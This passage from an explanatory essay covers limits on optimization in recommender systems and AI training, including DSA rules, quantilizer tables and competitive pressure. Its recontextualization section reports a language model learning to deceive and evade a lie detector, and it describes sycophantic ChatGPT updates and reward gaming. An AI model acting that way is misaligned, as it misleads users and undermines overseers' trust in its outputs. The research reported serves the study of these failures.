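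A feed option without profiling can still optimize strongly for a proxy such as watch time. For example, it could show everyone the videos with the longest average watch time. It couldn't single out the vulnerable 2 percent, as Williams and colleagues' assistant did, but it could show everyone clips that play on common fears. Article 38 limits the information the system uses about each person, but not how strongly it optimizes for its proxy.

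Reviglio and Fabbri, in *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, examined the controls platforms offered in late 2024. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all had a non-personalized feed, but their other controls were mostly filters for particular words or hashtags. The platforms seemed to interpret Article 27 as requiring easy access only to controls that already existed. Users of Douyin, the Chinese short-video app, had more control. They could open a category such as food, choose among subcategories like restaurants or traditional snacks, and set how much weight each should have.

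How a platform presents a choice can matter as much as whether it exists. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines advise platforms to present the profiled and non-profiled options equally and not to nudge people towards the profiled one. While someone uses the non-profiled option, the platform should also stop collecting and processing data to profile them. Otherwise, the platform could keep profiling a user who left the profiled feed for a month, then use that data to personalize the feed when they returned.

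Articles 34 and 35 of the Act also require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those from the design of their recommenders (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In November 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok on these grounds. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect", in which people who show interest in a troubling subject are shown more of it. According to Telecompaper's *EU says TikTok feeds failing to protect users' mental health*, the Commission considers that TikTok failed to assess this risk adequately, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

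Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that TikTok disputes the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The EU is treating TikTok as responsible for how strongly its feed responds to users, whether or not they could have chosen another feed.

### Who changes the settings?

In the experiment on X, about a quarter of participants had left the default feed, which gives one indication of how many people use such a choice. However, the sample consisted of fairly active users who had agreed to take surveys. Those who had switched were somewhat older than the rest, and 63 percent had a college education, compared with 56 percent of those on the default. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, an optional limit protects some groups more than others.

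Milli and colleagues note that platforms observe far fewer survey answers and uses of buttons like "show less" than clicks and views, which makes it harder to optimize for what people say they want. They also cite research in which users who had controls still struggled to get the recommendations they wanted. Low use of a setting therefore doesn't prove that people are content, since they may not know about it or may have tried it and seen no difference.

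In *Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026), 22 volunteers in six countries used a film recommender for 53 days. It kept their viewing history on their own devices and let them switch at any time between a personalized list and a more diverse one, in which 60 percent of the titles came from varied genres. They could also block titles, ask why the system had recommended something, or stop sharing what it had learned from them.

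The volunteers made 248 changes to their settings, about eleven each, and rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 on average. They clicked on 65.37 percent of recommendations in the personalized mode and 62.07 percent in the diverse one. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalization when they have an explicit choice, and that diversity works best when it is optional.

The click rates don't establish this. The system made only 1,867 recommendations. Even if these were split evenly between the modes and every click were independent, the 3.3-point gap would be only about 1.5 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. Clicks by the same person are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger. The volunteers also chose when to use each mode, and someone might turn on diversity when nothing on the usual list appeals to them. Finally, a click rate measures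 engagement with the items shown. How often people chose each mode, and whether they were glad of it later, would be better evidence of what they prefer.

The trial shows that some people will adjust a recommender frequently when the controls are prominent and the effects are immediate. But the participants had volunteered for a study about control, so we can't infer from their behavior how many of a platform's ordinary users would do the same.

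### The case for limits set by designers

A weaker optimizer still selects content for its users. If designers decide that a tenth of every political feed must come from the opposing side, they replace posts that people might want with posts that the designers think they should see. This is paternalistic because it overrides people's choices for their own good, and it fits poorly with the aim of helping them act on goals they endorse.

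The objection is weaker against a limit that only reduces pressure on users. When a platform stops favouring the most gripping videos in its feed, it does less to hold users' attention, but they can still search for those videos. Similarly, a shop might stop placing sweets beside the till but keep them on the shelves. Imposed variety goes further because it pushes users in a direction that someone else has chosen.

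Supporters of designers' limits can also reply that users are badly placed to protect themselves. People can't resist influence they don't notice, and most participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment noticed none. Someone who does notice and switches the algorithm off still follows the accounts it led them to follow. And since most people keep whatever feed they are given, designers can't avoid choosing for them how strongly it optimizes.

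Some of the harm also falls on other people. A user may happily choose a feed full of insults aimed at a rival party, but that choice affects the party's members, and individual settings give them no say in it.

### The case for control over the target

The argument for user control begins with the fact that users can often tell whether they enjoyed a video or regretted it, which designers can't learn from watch time. When Milli and colleagues asked people which political tweets they wanted, people tended to prefer tweets other than the ones the engagement ranking had selected.

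User control can also change what a system optimizes for, which a limit on optimization can't do. Someone learning Spanish might be very happy with a feed that optimized hard for helping them learn it. Limiting every recommender would weaken that feed as well as the ones that waste people's time.

A company that earns money from attention has reason to set the limit where it loses little revenue, then describe the result as protection. Letting users decide avoids relying on the company's goodwill, provided that the options differ in ways that matter.

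In *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025) take the argument beyond individual settings. They hold that because the largest platforms perform a public function, people have a legitimate claim, as democratic citizens and not only as consumers, to have their interests respected in what these systems optimize. The right they propose would require recommenders to promote people's effective enjoyment of fundamental rights and civic values.

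Two of the central values come from the philosopher Iris Marion Young. Self-development means being able to develop and use one's capacities, and self-determination means taking part in deciding one's actions and the conditions in which one acts. Naudts and colleagues add that recommenders should promote these values under conditions of inclusivity, political equality, reasonableness and publicity. They criticize how the Digital Services Act approaches the function of recommenders, and propose the right as both an alternative standard and a way to interpret existing law.

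The proposal would redirect the same optimization technology toward users' self-development rather than reduce its use. Its criticism is limited to optimization that serves the platform under the name of personalization. Engineers would still have to turn self-development into something measurable, so Maier and colleagues' objection applies here too, and a right to a better target might also require a limit on how far that target is optimized.

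### Where they conflict and where they combine

The two approaches conflict most clearly when people want what a limit is meant to prevent. If a user asks for a feed without political opponents, a designer who values exposure to other views has to refuse or give up that aim. Naudts and colleagues' standard doesn't automatically favour the user, since civic values such as political equality might justify showing people some views they would decline to see. A strict defender of personal choice would reject that justification.

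The conflict is milder when a person has competing wishes, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model. A setting that users can change in one tap gives control to the impulsive self. Designers could let people tighten a limit immediately but make them wait until the next day to loosen it. Users would still decide how much optimization to accept, but they couldn't loosen the limit mid-session.

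Reviglio and Fabbri propose that users set the percentage of personalized content in their feeds. This could work alongside a designer's limit on how strongly the personalized part optimizes. Suppose the personalized part is a quantilizer and the rest is an ordinary feed with 0.2 percent manipulative clips, as in the earlier example. The share of manipulative clips in the whole feed is then at most:

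| Personalized share chosen by the user | Personalized part with q = 0.01 | Personalized part with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The designer's limit makes the largest difference in the top row, where users who never change the setting would be if full personalization were the default. The user's setting lets people who want more protection choose a stricter limit without making everyone else's feed duller. Neither limit helps if manipulative clips are already common in the ordinary feed.

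Milli and colleagues tested another combination on their collected tweets. People could answer only yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see a tweet, so many tweets tied. The original stated-preference feed broke these ties at random. A modified version ranked tweets without hostility towards the reader's opponents above tied tweets with it. This greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

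That feed still ranked tweets by the user's answers first, and used the designers' preference only to break ties. This is a modest form of paternalism, because it never places a tweet someone rejected above one they asked for. The designers have more influence when users have fewer answers to choose from, so a scale with ten answers instead of three would reduce that influence by producing fewer ties.

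## What does limiting optimization cost in usefulness?

Limiting a system's optimization can lower its proxy score, reduce its true value to users, or lose the company users or revenue. Only the reduction in true value is a loss to the user. Companies measure scores and revenue every day but rarely measure true value, so they can easily mistake a drop in engagement for a drop in usefulness.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic text from some of them, removing about 7 percent of the posts and comments they would have seen. These users spent 9.2 percent less time on Facebook and saw 27 percent fewer advertisements there.

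In a second experiment, with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments. But there were signs that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones, which suggests they disliked the posts that had drawn them in. Profanity did not raise the amount people wanted, and some found it entertaining, so hiding all toxic posts might take away something users value.

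The company's loss may also be temporary. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collected evidence from public accounts and leaked documents after a workshop with staff from seven platforms. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's. Facebook did the reverse, removing several quality measures from the ranking for some users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

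An apparent loss from limiting optimization can also become a gain when creators respond to it. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can attract engagement by improving their work or by using tricks that take less effort. Once creators adapt to a ranking based on engagement, that ranking can produce less engagement than one based on quality, and users can end up worse off than with random recommendations. But a platform often can't observe quality well enough to rank by it.

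### A worked example

Suppose the true value of ordinary options follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy adds an independent error of the same size. If a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q, then

average true value = φ(z) / (q√2),

where z is the number of standard deviations above average at which the top fraction begins, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The last column of the table adds a few manipulative options. They make up 0.1 percent of the total, score above everything else on the proxy, and have a true value of −20.

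| Top fraction (q) | Proxy score, ordinary options only | True value, ordinary options only | True value with manipulative options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| 7% | 2.71 | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | −0.28 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | −20 |

With only ordinary options, choosing from the top 10 percent instead of the top 0.1 percent lowers the proxy score by 2.28 points and the true value by 1.14. The rest of the drop in score was error, which never benefited anyone. The loss in true value leaves users with little more than half the value they could have had.

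Manipulative options reverse the comparison. At q = 1 percent, a tenth of the picks are manipulative and subtract 2 points from the average, while the rest add only 1.72. The best cutoff is near 7 percent. Designers who watched only the proxy would have no warning that q was too small, because the average proxy score keeps rising as q shrinks. Demski and Garrabrant describe a quantilizer's setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

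The best cutoff depends on how common the manipulative options are and how much harm they do:

| Share of manipulative options | True value −5 | True value −20 | True value −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 7% | 24% |
| 1% | 16% | 41% | 92% |

Designers seldom know either number. If they assume a share of 0.01 percent and a value of −20, they will choose from the top 0.9 percent and expect an average true value of 1.67. If the share is really 0.1 percent, they will average −0.50, which is worse than picking at random from all the options. The opposite mistake does less damage. Designers who choose from the top 7 percent when the share is only 0.01 percent average 1.33 instead of 1.67.

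The example is deliberately harsh. It gives manipulative options a value of −20, twenty standard deviations below average, and puts them all at the top of the ranking. If they were spread evenly through the ranking, they would lower the average by only 0.02 at any cutoff, and a limit would again reduce usefulness with almost no benefit.

### Google DeepMind's objection

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI. It describes the intuition behind satisficers and quantilizers, which is that a system needs more optimization pressure to discover how to game its reward than to discover the behaviour its designers want. However, Shah and colleagues don't expect the safety benefits of these designs to justify their drawbacks, because limiting optimization restricts an agent's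 planning and execution uniformly, which they expect to reduce performance significantly.

A small loss at each step of a plan can add up to a large one. Suppose a task has twenty steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 82 percent of its tasks. If a limit lowers the success rate for each step to 95 percent, the agent finishes only 36 percent. This is less of a problem for limits on a video feed, because one dull video doesn't ruin the next.

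Shah and colleagues predict how limited optimization will affect performance but do not measure it. They say most forms have not been tried in the most advanced systems, and more experiments are needed to learn how much each one reduces performance in exchange for safety. They are more hopeful about combining short planning horizons with an overseer's approval, as in Farquhar and colleagues' MONA, although they note that a naive version could leave an agent unable to plan far ahead.

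### Limiting only the doubtful choices

The best reply to Shah and colleagues is that designers can restrict the limit to the choices where they trust the proxy least. In the worked example, suppose a filter removes nine out of ten manipulative options and no ordinary ones. Manipulative options then fall from 0.1 to 0.01 percent of the total, so designers can choose from the top 0.9 percent instead of the top 7 percent, which raises the average true value from 1.06 to 1.67.

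Yu and colleagues confine the limit to unfamiliar answers, which they penalize. On school mathematics, the penalty raised even the highest accuracy, so it didn't reduce usefulness there. But their main results compare the penalty with an unrestrained reward model rather than with a uniform limit, so they don't show how much usefulness designers preserve by confining the limit.

Such a limit needs a good measure of doubt. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that an ordinary reward model gives a single score, with no principled indication of how uncertain it is. They propose a model that gives a range of possible rewards r with their probabilities. Training would then use

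adjusted reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where β is also the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose one answer is certain to earn 2, and another has a 90 percent chance of earning 3 and a 10 percent chance of earning −7. Both average 2. The certain answer keeps its reward of 2 whatever β is, while the doubtful one gets 1.41 at β = 10 and −4.70 at β = 1. As the general penalty gets weaker, the formula becomes stricter about doubtful answers.

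Recommenders can use a simpler version, in which designers identify whole subjects where the proxy is unreliable. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise the rank of political posts. Two other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they also used modified rankings for political and health content. A change like this doesn't affect the ranking of other subjects, such as cooking videos.

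Applying a limit only in some cases has its own risks. Immorlica and colleagues found, both in their model and in Twitter data, that better content also tends to use more tricks to attract engagement, so a filter for tricks may remove some of the best material. A penalty for uncertainty won't help when a reward model is wrong but has low uncertainty. For example, if raters consistently prefer flattery, the model will score flattery highly with little uncertainty.

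### Recontextualization

Researchers tested another way to avoid the cost in 2025, with a method called recontextualization. It leaves the reward and the optimization pressure alone but changes the instructions that accompany each answer:

1. The model answers a request under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, such as "be honest to the user".
2. The reward function scores the answer as usual.
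3. Before training on the answer, the developers replace the instructions with more permissive ones, such as an instruction to lie.

The model learns from answers it gave when told to behave well, and learns to give similar answers even when its instructions permit worse ones. If a dishonest answer still earns a high reward, training links that answer to instructions that permitted dishonesty.

In the main comparison with a KL penalty, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to write emails while a lie detector that caught 70 percent of lies checked them. The labels used to train the reward model gave 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. If the model lied at random, a lie would score 0.3 · 2 − 0.7 · 1 = −0.1 on average, less than the 1 point for the truth. But a model that learned to evade the detector could score higher by lying.

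Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by up to 48.6 percentage points, while one version of recontextualization lowered it by 1.7 points. A strong enough KL penalty also prevented the model from learning to deceive, but it held back the training reward more than recontextualization did. Recontextualized models also had the highest true reward, in which deceptive answers scored zero.

In another experiment, the reward favoured both good answers and sycophantic ones. The best recontextualized models earned a true reward of about 16.5, compared with 15.5 after ordinary training, and their answers to prompts that invited flattery were about as good.

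Recontextualization can also make a model less useful. In the email experiment, accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 68 percent to about 65 percent with ordinary training and to as low as 51 percent with recontextualization, perhaps because the model had learned from answers that didn't do what the instructions asked. When the detector caught 95 percent of lies, ordinary training achieved a higher true reward than recontextualization, 1.90 compared with 1.71, so developers who already have a good reward get worse results by using the method. Developers who use it also need some idea of what might go wrong, although in one test a general instruction to overfit the grading criteria worked better than one describing the exact cheat.

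These were small experiments, and the comparison with KL penalties used one model and three training runs for each method. They are still evidence against the assumption that developers must give up a large part of the reward to prevent gaming.

### When competitors don't hold back

A company that limits its optimization may lose users to one that doesn't. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment, people who had an extension hide toxic posts in their feeds spent 22 percent more time on other sites, mainly other social media, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that hid such posts itself would lose revenue, and its users would be only partly protected.

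OpenAI has faced competitive pressure to keep people using ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the sycophantic GPT-4o update stood out in trials because people were more likely to return to it daily. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and which outside experts considered safer. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

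It is hard to tell how much of this was a loss to users. Some said the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. When OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, though according to Fortune (2026) only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still used it daily. Their attachment could reflect real companionship, dependence on flattery, or both.

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, model how competition can make restraint costly. Each platform chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive one is worth less to join but harder to leave alone. One form they suggest for the value of spending a hours on a platform with addictiveness d is

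1 − e^(−(a − d)).

Suppose someone has two hours a day to divide between two platforms, and spending that time has no other cost:

| Addictiveness | Hours on first platform | Hours on second platform | Total value to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addictive (d = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
| First platform only (d = 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| Both addictive (d = 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |

Each platform gains a quarter of an hour by becoming addictive, whatever the other does. When both do it, neither ends up with more time than before, and the user loses 38 percent of the value. If making a service addictive costs money, the platforms may also be better off holding back together, but neither can safely do so alone.

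This result depends on attention being scarce. When people have time to spare, competition can make platforms less addictive, because users can refuse to join the worst ones. Ichihashi and Kim also find that a cap on usage can reduce addictiveness, and that platforms that earn money only by charging a fixed price have no reason to be addictive.

A restrained platform can sometimes compete with a more addictive rival without copying it. In the model from *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), a platform may respond to such a rival by showing fewer advertisements, giving up profit to keep its users. Its usage can even end up higher than before.

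Shah and colleagues warn that, for the severe risks they consider, restraint by some developers may accomplish little if another moves ahead without regard to safety. One careful company therefore can't protect everyone by giving up profit. A rule that binds every competitor would prevent rivals from taking a careful company's customers, but it would not restore any true value lost to the limit itself.

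### Which tasks suit a limit?

Limiting optimization reduces usefulness least when many answers are acceptable and missing the best one does little harm. Someone choosing a film for the evening might be happy with any of a hundred, so a random choice among them loses little. But if a system that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations picked its warnings at random from a long list of plausible ones, it might leave out the one that mattered.

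Limiting optimization works badly for tasks with one right answer. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer can make any answer, harmful or correct, at most ten times as likely, so it succeeds at most 1 percent of the time. With a reliable proof checker, the model could instead make 5,000 attempts and succeed 99 percent of the time. The checker rejects wrong proofs however many the model tries, so stopping early would lose correct answers without preventing any exploitation.

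Developers already make this distinction in training. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training models to reason, drops the KL penalty because such a model may need to move far from its starting behaviour. It also replaces the learned reward model with a simple check of the final answer, to avoid reward hacking. Developers could train an assistant this way on mathematics and still apply a strong KL penalty when it learns from users' approval.

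Reliable checkers are uncommon, however. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lists proof assistants, answer keys and test suites for code, but notes that most fields have no equivalent and that a wrong program can still pass a finite set of tests. Without a checker, extra attempts soon stop helping. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples eventually exceeded 95 percent, but the accuracy of answers chosen by majority vote or a reward model stopped improving at around 100 samples. Capping samples at that point would have lost little accuracy, even though further samples contained correct answers to more problems.
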